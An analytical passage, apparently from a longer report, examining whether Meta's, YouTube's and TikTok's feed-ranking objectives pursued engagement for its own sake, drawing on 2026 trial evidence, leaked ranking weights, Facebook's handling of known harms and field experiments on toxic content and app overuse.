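Whether the rankers served their operators depends on whether the operators wanted engagement for itself or as a sign that users were satisfied. Lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have made some of its internal goals public. People who set the goals or built the systems at YouTube and TikTok have given their own accounts.

These documents record goals at different levels. A company target is a result that executives want from the whole business, such as 12% more time spent. A team target is a number managers use to judge one group of employees. The ranker's objective is the quantity the software uses to score posts.

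A company can pursue its target without changing the ranker. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) lists a heavily redacted Meta document about "School Blasts", mass notifications sent during the school day to attract more high-school users. A company can also drop a target for time spent while its ranker keeps favouring posts that hold people's attention. An executive's email about time spent is therefore good evidence of the executive's goals but only indirect evidence of what the ranker favoured.

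### Meta's targets for time

In emails from 2014 and 2015, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out aims for increasing the time people spent on its platforms. The lawyer Mark Lanier showed the emails to jurors in Los Angeles in early 2026, during the first trial over claims that social media companies addict young people. His client, a 20-year-old Californian whom court documents call K.G.M., had sued Meta and YouTube, among others.

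Accounts of the 2015 email differ on the period its 12% goal covered. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the goal as a 12% increase for 2016. Attorney General Lynn Fitch's *Meta suit summary* (2024), which sets out Mississippi's case against the company, gives it as 12% over three years. Tech Emails, an archive of correspondence from court cases, dates the email to 28 December 2015 and quotes a line introducing "what I hope we accomplish in 2016".

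That line favours the one-year reading, but a list of hopes for 2016 could include a longer-term target. Mississippi's summary quotes the email for the 12% but gives the three-year period in its own words, so the period could be the lawyers' interpretation. A rise of 12% over three years is just under 4% a year, which is a much less ambitious target than 12% in one year. On either reading, this was a company target set by the person with the most power over such targets.

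A New York Times article reprinted by West Hawaii Today (2024) describes a 2016 survey that found Snapchat had overtaken Instagram in popularity among young people. According to Tennessee's lawsuit, Zuckerberg then told executives to get teenagers to spend more time on the company's platforms. In November 2016 an employee wrote to executives that the "overall company goal is total teen time spent", and that participating teams should increase the number of people working on projects for teenagers by at least 50%. The staffing request shows that the company was starting to turn this goal into team targets.

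Jurors in Los Angeles saw a similar email about plans for 2017. According to MLex, a legal news service, the email said Zuckerberg had decided that teens were the company's top priority. The attached slides listed time spent as a "top line goal" and under-13s as a "big bet", although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Lanier also produced documents about increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* reports that Zuckerberg replied that he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years earlier.

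The sources above don't describe how the ranker scored posts, but a public notice does in part. In April 2016, four months after Zuckerberg's email, Meta (2016), then called Facebook, announced that its News Feed ranking would start to predict how long each user would spend looking at an article. The company was therefore adding viewing time to the ranker while its chief executive wanted users to spend more time on Facebook. But predicted viewing time was one factor among many, and the notice doesn't give its weight.

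Later documents use softer language. Lanier showed jurors "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). That is a 15% increase in three years, more than the 12% sought in the 2015 email if that also covered three years. A milestone may be a target or a planning forecast, and the label alone doesn't show which. If these were forecasts, Meta expected people to spend more time on Instagram but hadn't necessarily told anyone to make that happen. Either way, the milestones were for the whole app and were not the ranker's objective.

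### Zuckerberg's explanation

Zuckerberg didn't deny that Meta had once set goals for time spent. He testified that he later decided he didn't want teams to have them, and that the company "focused on utility and value instead". In New Mexico, which had sued Meta under its consumer protection law, prosecutors played a second jury a deposition that Zuckerberg had recorded in 2025. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) reports that he conceded he had set employees goals for increasing the time teenagers spent on the platform, while the company was trying to expand its revenue and user base. He said time spent was "one of the major engagement goals", but that from some point in 2017 the company had focused on other metrics.

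Most of the explicit documents fit that date. Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’ to keep underage users off*, which describes a complaint by a group of states, mentions an April 2017 email about ways to increase users' time. The email could have come just before the change. The article also mentions a target of 10% more time on Instagram between 2016 and 2021. If Meta kept that target for its full term, the target outlasted the change by about four years. But companies often abandon long-term targets early, so the end date doesn't prove that Zuckerberg was wrong.

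The 2023 milestones are harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that "I don't give our Instagram team goals around increasing the amount of time" people spend. Taken literally, the statement is about team targets, and a company could project 46 minutes a day without giving any team that number to meet. The distinction matters less in practice than in court, because employees who know that their executives expect 46 minutes have a reason to aim for it, even if no one calls it a goal.

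A company can stop setting goals for time spent and still pursue engagement. Facebook's 2018 ranking change, for example, emphasized interactions between people more than time. "Other metrics" could mean better measures of what users value or other kinds of engagement, and Zuckerberg's account of the change is compatible with both.

Zuckerberg explained the milestones by calling time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. He called it a "basic assumption" that people will do something more if it is valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues' well-meaning company goes wrong by making the same assumption. Lanier asked Zuckerberg whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. He answered, "I think that that can be true, but I don't think that applies here."

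That answer accepts that time spent can be a bad proxy for value but denies that it was one for Instagram. To support the denial, Meta would need to compare time spent with something closer to value, such as what users say afterwards. It collects such evidence by surveying users on whether a post was worth their time. A company that cared only about minutes would have little reason to ask, unless the answers helped it predict who would stay. Zuckerberg also rejected the claim that Meta's algorithm is designed simply to maximise engagement. Given the surveys, he may be right that engagement is not the only goal, but without the ranking weights nobody outside the company can tell how much the survey answers count against clicks and viewing time.

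The documents about teenagers fit his explanation less well. If Meta wanted people to spend more time only because that showed they were getting something worthwhile, it is odd to single out an age group and demand 50% more staff to work on it. Competition with Snapchat explains this better. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue, which makes a quick profit an unlikely motive. But a 2020 company document showed that people who joined Facebook at 11 were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* takes its title from another internal study, of long-term retention among children of about 10 to 12. A user who joins young and stays for decades can be worth a lot to an advertising business, even if they bring in almost nothing as a teenager.

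Zuckerberg answered arguments about profit by saying that people who have a bad experience will leave. "I don't care about what happens in terms of the next quarter or so", he told the jury. That is a sensible argument for a company that plans decades ahead, and it suggests that Meta's commercial interests overlap with its users' interests, though the overlap could be small. As in Ichihashi and Kim's model, the risk of losing users stops a company from making them miserable but still lets it waste a lot of their time.

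Time spent may therefore have been a proxy for both value to users, as Zuckerberg said, and revenue, as the deposition suggests. While the two rise together, an executive doesn't need to decide which matters more, and a document that contains the goal "increase time spent" doesn't show which one the executive put first.

### YouTube's billion hours

Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, and Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, describe the company's goal in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book about corporate goal-setting. They explain that in 2012 YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the existing amount. Wojcicki supported the target, and YouTube reached it in October 2016.

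Goodrow had argued that watch time was a better measure than views, which rewarded videos that got people to click and then disappointed them. To persuade colleagues, he compared two videos for someone who wants to know how to tie a bow tie. One teaches this clearly in a minute. The other lasts ten minutes and is very entertaining, but the viewer may still not know how to tie one at the end. Goodrow wanted YouTube to rank the longer video first because, he reasoned, viewers are by definition happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video.

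Goodrow's argument depends on the words "by definition." If watching for longer means being happier, watch time is no longer a proxy, and no survey of viewers could show that it had gone wrong. The bow tie example also closely resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' example of instructional videos, in which longer viewing was a bad sign. Goodrow may well have been right about people who came to YouTube for entertainment, but he was much less likely to be right about people who needed instructions in a hurry.

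Three YouTube engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, described the company's ranker in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, published in 2016, the year of the deadline. They wrote that the company kept adjusting the final ranking objective in A/B tests, but that it was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one occasion on which a user sees a video suggested.

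Suppose a user has a 20% chance of clicking on one video and would then watch it for two minutes, and a 10% chance of clicking on another and would then watch it for eight. A feed ranked by the chance of a click would put the first video on top. If the feed were ranked by expected watch time, the second would come first, with 0.8 minutes to the first video's 0.4.

YouTube's company target and its ranker's objective were close to the same, and both were public. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software took up a goal of its own. YouTube's engineers asked for more hours of viewing, though they may not have foreseen what people would end up watching.

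YouTube was willing to give up some watch time. Wojcicki and Goodrow describe a decision to stop recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos, which lowered watch time by half a percent in the first three weeks. The company kept the change, and watch time among the affected viewers later recovered. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, a 2021 post on the company's blog, Goodrow described a different measure. He wrote that not all watch time is equal, and that YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and it trains a model to predict the ratings of people who don't answer. By then, at least, YouTube treated watch time as a proxy that needed correcting. But half a percent is a small loss, and accepting it is weak evidence of what the company would have done if watch time had fallen by 10%.

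### TikTok's leaked document

The New York Times obtained a document titled "TikTok Algo 101", which TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written to explain the ranking to colleagues without technical training. Ben Smith described it in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), and TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. It gives the company's "ultimate goal" as adding daily active users. To reach that goal, TikTok had chosen to optimise for retention, meaning whether users come back, and for time spent. The document then gives a rough formula for scoring each video:

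Score = (P<sub>like</sub> × V<sub>like</sub>) + (P<sub>comment</sub> × V<sub>comment</sub>) + (E<sub>playtime</sub> × V<sub>playtime</sub>) + (P<sub>play</sub> × V<sub>play</sub>)

Each P is the predicted chance that the user will take a particular action, and E is the expected playing time. The Vs are weights, as in X's formula.

This short document covers a company target (daily users), the metrics that serve it (retention and time) and the ranker's objective (the score). Sources that cover all three are much rarer than sources that cover only one. Although retention is one of the metrics, the score has no term for it, presumably because it is hard to attribute whether someone opens the app tomorrow to one video. The score uses likes, comments and playing time as proxies instead. The document omits the values of the weights, as does the code that X released in 2025, and says that the real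 equation is much more complicated.

TikTok's stated goals offer the least support for the idea that engagement was a proxy for users' satisfaction. The company wanted people to spend more time in the app so that it would have more daily users, which is another kind of engagement. The document warns that someone who repeatedly sees the same kind of video will get bored, but presents this as a problem because a bored user closes the app. An introductory guide for staff isn't a full statement of what executives cared about, and they may have had other aims it doesn't mention. But it is about as direct as evidence gets of what the engineers understood their job to be.

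### What the juries decided

In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing harm to Kaley, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it doesn't require intent to harm. A company could be negligent whether it honestly mistook engagement for value and didn't check, or wanted the engagement regardless. The punitive damages bear more closely on the companies' state of mind, because California law allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice here can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The damages therefore reflect a finding about what the companies knew and how much they cared, but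 they don't establish what the companies' rankers maximised.

The legal strategy gave jurors little reason to decide that question. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The defendants objected repeatedly when questions came close to the content itself. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that design can't be separated from content in this way. In his view, nobody would be addicted or sue if Instagram kept all its features but showed only videos of paint drying.

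Masnick uses his example to defend Section 230, but it also shows why the ranker matters, because endless scrolling only keeps people on an app if something picks posts they want to see. The plaintiffs treated algorithmic recommendations as another design feature, but jurors could find negligence without working out what the companies had set those recommendations to achieve.

The New Mexico jury decided a different kind of case a day earlier. It found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation brought the total to $375 million. Fortune (2026) reports that, in the jurors' view, Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it had learned about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. A company can conceal dangers whatever its feed is set to maximise,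 so this verdict doesn't show what the ranker's objective was either.

In August 2026 the judge in the same case, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to deal with the harm. KANW (2026), a public radio station, reports that he agreed with the state that Meta had created addictive algorithms. This is the closest any of these decisions came to addressing the ranker, but "addictive" describes an algorithm's effect on people rather than the quantity it was built to increase. The privacy association IAPP notes that one of the two kinds of nuisance he found requires knowledge, so the ruling is evidence about what Meta knew as well as what its platforms did.

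Meta's defence is mostly about causation. It says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer accepted that Kaley had struggled, but pointed to medical records of a turbulent home life and argued that she had used the platforms to cope. Zuckerberg maintained that research hasn't proved that social media causes mental health problems. If the defence is right, there is much less harm for anyone's goals to explain. But the defence doesn't help to establish what those goals were, since a company can want more of people's time whether or not the extra time hurts them.

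Both cases are still in dispute. The Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube planned to appeal too. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta is challenging the jury's verdict in New Mexico and said it would also appeal the judge's order there.

Two other cases produced no verdict and no findings about what the companies had told their rankers to do. A federal trial in Oakland, where several states had put the "teen time spent" email in evidence, ended early when Meta settled with the states in August 2026. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began in late October, in a case brought by two teenagers, K.D.B. and S.J. MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October for an undisclosed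 sum. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) adds that Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November, after TikTok and YouTube had done so.

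## What companies did when they learned of harm

How executives respond to evidence of harm can show whether they wanted users' time for itself or took it as a sign that people were happy, which a target for time spent doesn't show on its own. If a company learns that its ranker has a harmful side effect and keeps the objective when it could change it, it has accepted the harm in exchange for whatever the objective brings in. If it changes the objective, the old one wasn't quite what it wanted.

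How much a decision reveals depends on what the company expected the change to cost.

| | Company expects to lose engagement | Company expects to lose nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the change | It minds the harm more than the lost engagement | Almost any company would do this |
| Refuses | It prefers the engagement, harm included | Something else is the reason, such as politics, doubt or neglect |

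The cases in which a fix would reduce engagement are the most useful, but even they can mislead. Researchers may know things that executives don't, and executives disagree with one another, so "the company knew" may be true of some employees and not others. The person who decides may have good reason to doubt the evidence. A partial fix may mean that the company didn't want a full one, or that the engineers couldn't do any better. And a company that changes course because reporters are asking questions is responding to the threat of bad publicity, and may not want the change itself.

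### YouTube gives up on clicks

According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely they were to be clicked, and clickbait thumbnails, including sexualised images, became ubiquitous. This led YouTube to switch to ranking by watch time, the measure Goodrow had argued for.

YouTube didn't want the clickbait that ranking by clicks produced, so it changed the objective. A company that cared about its viewers would have done this, but so would one that cared only about holding their attention, since a viewer who clicks and leaves in disgust is of little use to anybody, including advertisers. The change therefore shows that clicks were a proxy for something else, but not what that was.

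### Facebook's two reasons for "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, especially between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In October 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had given internal documents to regulators and Congress, he asked in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony* whether a company that put profits before people would have made the 2018 change.

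The documents contain a second reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. In an internal training video, an employee cited an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and also said that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

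Facebook therefore expected people to spend less time on the platform, but hoped they would comment more, post more and keep using it. In tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as predicted, but Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, cites a 2019 research note that recorded a rise in the time people spent looking at their feeds. These may be different measures, and for the test, the fall Facebook expected matters more than the change that followed.

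Both reasons could be sincere. Concern for users and concern for the business were each a reason to make the change, so the launch alone can't show which counted for more.

### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30 points. A comment was significant if it had roughly five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

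The multipliers are evidence that the stated purpose was sincere. Narayanan points out that a ranker built purely for engagement wouldn't need them, because it could learn from each user's behaviour whose posts got a response. He thinks Facebook added them to favour friends and family, even if that reduced short-term engagement. But they weren't strong enough to keep strangers' quarrels out. The formula took account of who wrote a comment and how long it was, but not what it said, so at 0.3 a six-word insult from a stranger still scored 9 points, as much as nine likes before any multiplier.

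According to Metz, the company arrived at these numbers in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, to predict how many more posts their authors would then write. The final weights combined the survey results with these predictions. For example, many users said they cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added got the full 30 points.

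Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noticed that the document describing this work mentions no survey about the content of posts or comments. Facebook had asked people whether they valued comments, but not which ones. This omission looks more like haste than a plan to spread anger. Stray and colleagues called MSI an explicit proxy for well-being and noted in 2021 that nobody had published results on whether well-being had improved.

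### Reports of an angrier feed

The first warnings came within months. In the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was now doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals were struggling.

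In November a Facebook researcher checked the complaint and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher wrote that the financial incentives the algorithms created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

Political parties told Facebook much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

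These witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and parties that run nasty campaigns would rather not take responsibility for them. Still, rivals in several countries had no obvious reason to invent the same story, and Facebook's own figures on clicks supported it. An A/B test would have missed the effect because both groups of users got the angrier posts.

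Evidence from outside the companies is thinner. The Engadget article *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local American political parties. By early 2019, total shares of Republican posts had doubled relative to those of Democratic posts, though the researchers couldn't be sure why.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied to the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions". Few staff had said it was. By 2019 the company had good evidence that its ranking rewarded hostile posts, and much weaker evidence that those posts made the public more polarised. *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes experiments during the 2020 election that changed what people saw in their feeds without substantially affecting polarisation.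 Those results help Facebook's case today, but they did not exist when the company was deciding what to do about MSI.

### The reshare fix

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Attention later turned to downstream MSI, a part of the formula that raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further down the chain. The boost had little to do with whether that user would be glad to see the post.

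Facebook found in early tests that reducing the boost for civic and health posts also reduced false content. It didn't want the boost to increase false content on those topics, so it made the change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to go further. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing a wider change, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

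The wider change, removing the boost from all posts, would have mattered most outside the United States. The narrow version worked only on posts that Facebook's software recognised as civic or health-related, and *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked Facebook plan, says the software missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. The plan proposed testing the wider change for a month in most of the highest-risk countries. The change was intended for crises, and even then the plan called for tracking meaningful social interactions (MSI) and visits alongside inflammatory content.

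Zuckerberg gave this answer after hearing about a fault in MSI itself. Someone who valued MSI only as a sign of well-being would want to know whether the interactions at stake were good ones, because a rule against any material loss of MSI protects bad interactions too. The charitable reading of his answer, that he was weighing one benefit against another, assumes that MSI measured something good for users.

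Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, replied for the company in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He called it "just plain false" that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research, and wrote that some proposals come with trade-offs worse than the problem they would fix. That is surely true of some proposals, but in this case the trade-off described in Stepanov's memo was with meaningful social interactions (MSI).

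### The angry emoji

In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the leaked documents to trace the argument over the angry emoji for the Washington Post. From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes an employee who asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. A colleague answered another warning, about spam and clickbait, with "It's possible." At least one person had foreseen the harm, but this does not show that the company expected it.

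Facebook lowered the weight of reactions from five to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and "toxic" posts, and someone proposed counting them for less or not at all. The company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. An employee later explained that "the voice of caution" had won, because the change meant treating some emotions as better than others. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5, and in September it set the weight of angry reactions to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall.

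For at least a year, then, the company knowingly kept a harmful weight that was earning it nothing. It may have expected to lose something by changing it, but the recorded objection was about neutrality. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* describes engineers who had to guess the value of a new signal and then adjusted it. That account fits 2017 and 2018 well, but it fits 2019 less well, because staff had the data and a simple proposal by then and the company still left the weight unchanged.

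Publicity played some part too. Metz quotes a July 2020 document whose writers had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Both numbers were well below 1.5, so public relations may have determined the size of the last cut, but staff had been asking for a cut since 2019 for other reasons.

Some of Facebook's partial fixes failed for technical reasons. It could halve the score of a suspect post, which was enough for a typical post with a few hundred points. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had reached a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed. Narayanan suspects that another fix backfired. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high, and posts that start arguments reliably get comments.

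### Vetoes that had little to do with engagement

According to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), staff who proposed these fixes had to take them through a review, nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies", in which the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments had a say alongside the engineers. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set it up, said the review responded to a reasonable concern that engineers would let their own politics into the feed.

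Carlos Gomez Uribe's team proposed a change called Sparing Sharing to reduce the influence of the most active accounts. Someone who reacts to 1,500 posts influences an engagement-based ranking far more than someone who reacts to 15, and the most active accounts were also unusually partisan. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected that the change would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers, and colleagues remembered him bringing up a hypothetical troop of Girl Scouts selling cookies. The dispute went to Zuckerberg, who told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%.

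Uribe left within the year. He blamed the executives' narrow focus on how such changes would affect American politics, where they would have hit conservatives hardest. Refusing changes for that reason still meant tolerating the harm, but not necessarily for the sake of engagement. Another team at Facebook described some of its ideas for reducing polarisation as "antigrowth", so political and growth motives were both present, sometimes in the same meeting.

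When staff disagree, it can be hard to tell what the company wanted. Unresolved disputes went to Zuckerberg, and because he had the final say, his decisions are about the best evidence of it.

### "Bad for the world"

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* on an experiment that comes closer to a clean test. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. Engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed.

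People saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team's summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions" (visits), and said this had led them to try something else. The second version applied a weaker demotion to a larger set of posts. More of the objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, but visits and time spent didn't fall. Facebook approved this version.

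In this case, Facebook had measured the harm, found a remedy that worked, and knew that the remedy reduced visits. It adopted only as much of the remedy as it could without losing visits. The Times doesn't give the size of the drop, so we can't tell how large a loss Facebook was unwilling to accept. It's also unclear whether an executive ever rejected the stronger version. The engineers may have dropped it themselves because they knew what would be approved. Several employees told the Times that they often had to show that a proposal wouldn't hurt growth or anger powerful partisans.

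Facebook could make a better defence than the one it gave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective side of a user decides whether to open the app, so a drop in visits is more worrying than a drop in minutes. People may have come less often because they liked the new feed less, though they may also have had fewer arguments to check on. But users were surveyed about whether a post was good for the world, not whether it was good for them. If they enjoyed posts that they considered harmful to others, then by keeping those posts Facebook served its users at the expense of other people.

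Facebook's spokesman said that no change to News Feed is ever made "solely" because of its effect on time spent, but visits could still have been the deciding factor. Meta (2023) went further in written answers to the US Senate, saying that it wouldn't consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. That is reassuring about changes that increase both, but the experiment was about a change that reduces both, and Meta didn't explain in its answers what happens in that case.

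### When a mistake becomes a choice

Sorted by what the operator knew and did, the episodes look like this:

| Episode | Classification |
|---|---|
| YouTube's clickbait, until 2012 | Unwanted and corrected |
| Angrier posts after Facebook's launch of MSI, 2018 | Mostly unforeseen |
| Reshare boost for civic and health posts, until spring 2020 | Unwanted and corrected |
| Reshare boost for most other posts, from April 2020 | Foreseen and accepted |
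| Weight on angry reactions, 2017–2020 | Foreseen by a few, accepted in 2019, corrected in 2020 |
| Posts rated "bad for the world", 2020 | Corrected where it cost no visits, otherwise accepted |

The harm from MSI appears first as unforeseen and later as accepted, a shift that didn't require changing the boost for most reshared posts. If Zuckerberg meant what he said in January 2018, he was like Korinek and Balwit's dismayed developer. He had asked for comments as a sign of connection and got quarrels, which is a failure of direct alignment. By April 2020 he had heard the evidence and the proposed remedy, and had made the remedy conditional on MSI. From then on, the ranker was doing something its operator had decided to tolerate, and much of the harm fell on other people, which is a failure of social alignment.

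The change may have begun earlier. People who were present told Horwitz and Seetharaman that in September 2018 managers announced that the News Feed team's priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". If users wanted hostile posts about groups they disliked, and the posts broke no rules, Facebook wouldn't suppress them. A manager who says this has stopped treating harm to bystanders as a fault in the feed. But the announcement was about general priorities, whereas Stepanov's memo concerns a specific harm and fix, so April 2020 is the safer date for the change.

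A company can also reverse its decision to accept a harm. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. Zuckerberg had declined to make a similar change for all posts 16 months earlier. User surveys and criticism of Facebook's role in the run-up to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol both prompted the new approach.

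*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed more than five million posts from 40 news organisations. Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, with an especially steep fall for low-quality sources, while reactions to non-news pages rose. Reactions to news rose again in 2025 after Meta ended its policy of reducing news visibility. Either the company had changed its mind about what its users wanted, or the political consequences of showing them news had changed.

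## Whether other incentives would have produced another feed

Facebook turned down some fixes because they would have reduced visits, which suggests that a company with less to gain from visits would have built a better feed. But an operator that earned nothing from attention might still rank by engagement and do much the same harm, because engagement is easy to measure. Nobody can observe how Facebook would have developed without advertising, so researchers have tested parts of the claim by changing what people see, how long they look at it and who runs the feed.

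### What toxic posts earn

The argument from incentives assumes that cleaning up a feed costs money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube without the companies' help. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group without telling them. It treated text as toxic if at least about three in ten people would call it toxic.

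The extension hid 7% of what these users would have seen. They spent 9% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 fewer minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. At the advertising prices of the time, the two companies lost about $440 across all the participants. The loss per person was very small, but Facebook has about three billion users.

Some of this drop could have come from disturbing an order tuned for engagement, regardless of what the posts said. A second experiment makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers showed posts to 4,120 people in a survey, and those who saw more toxic ones were 18% more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. Toxic posts seem to draw engagement partly by making people curious. It is less clear whether people are glad to have seen them. Participants showed signs of wanting more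 money to read hateful posts again, but they didn't mind profane ones, which they found more entertaining than the clean versions.

Two side effects of hiding toxic posts strengthen the case against leaving the decision to the companies. People with cleaner feeds wrote posts that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, which benefits other users more than it benefits the company. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media. A company that hid toxic posts on its own would therefore lose some of its users' time to its rivals.

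In a larger experiment, changing the ranking had less effect on average engagement. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X for six months with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative added news from varied sources, and another favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats approved of. All five reduced hostility towards the other party, though only two did so by a statistically significant amount, and the largest effect was 0.044 standard deviations. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* reports that the researchers compare the effect to undoing about two and a half years of rising polarisation. Engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X, so on average it stayed level.

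The researchers don't know why X was different. Stafford guesses that X's ranking had become so infuriating that people welcomed a break from it. If so, money explains why Facebook and Reddit wouldn't adopt these rankers, but not why X wouldn't.

### Time that people would rather not spend

A company that sells advertising earns more the longer people use its product, even if they regret the time. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates how much time users regret, based on a 2020 experiment that tracked about 2,000 American adults' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

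To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so cutting back had made it easier to keep their use down.

To measure self-control, the study let another group of participants set themselves daily limits that locked an app once the time was up. The feature was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they expected to stick to their own plans.

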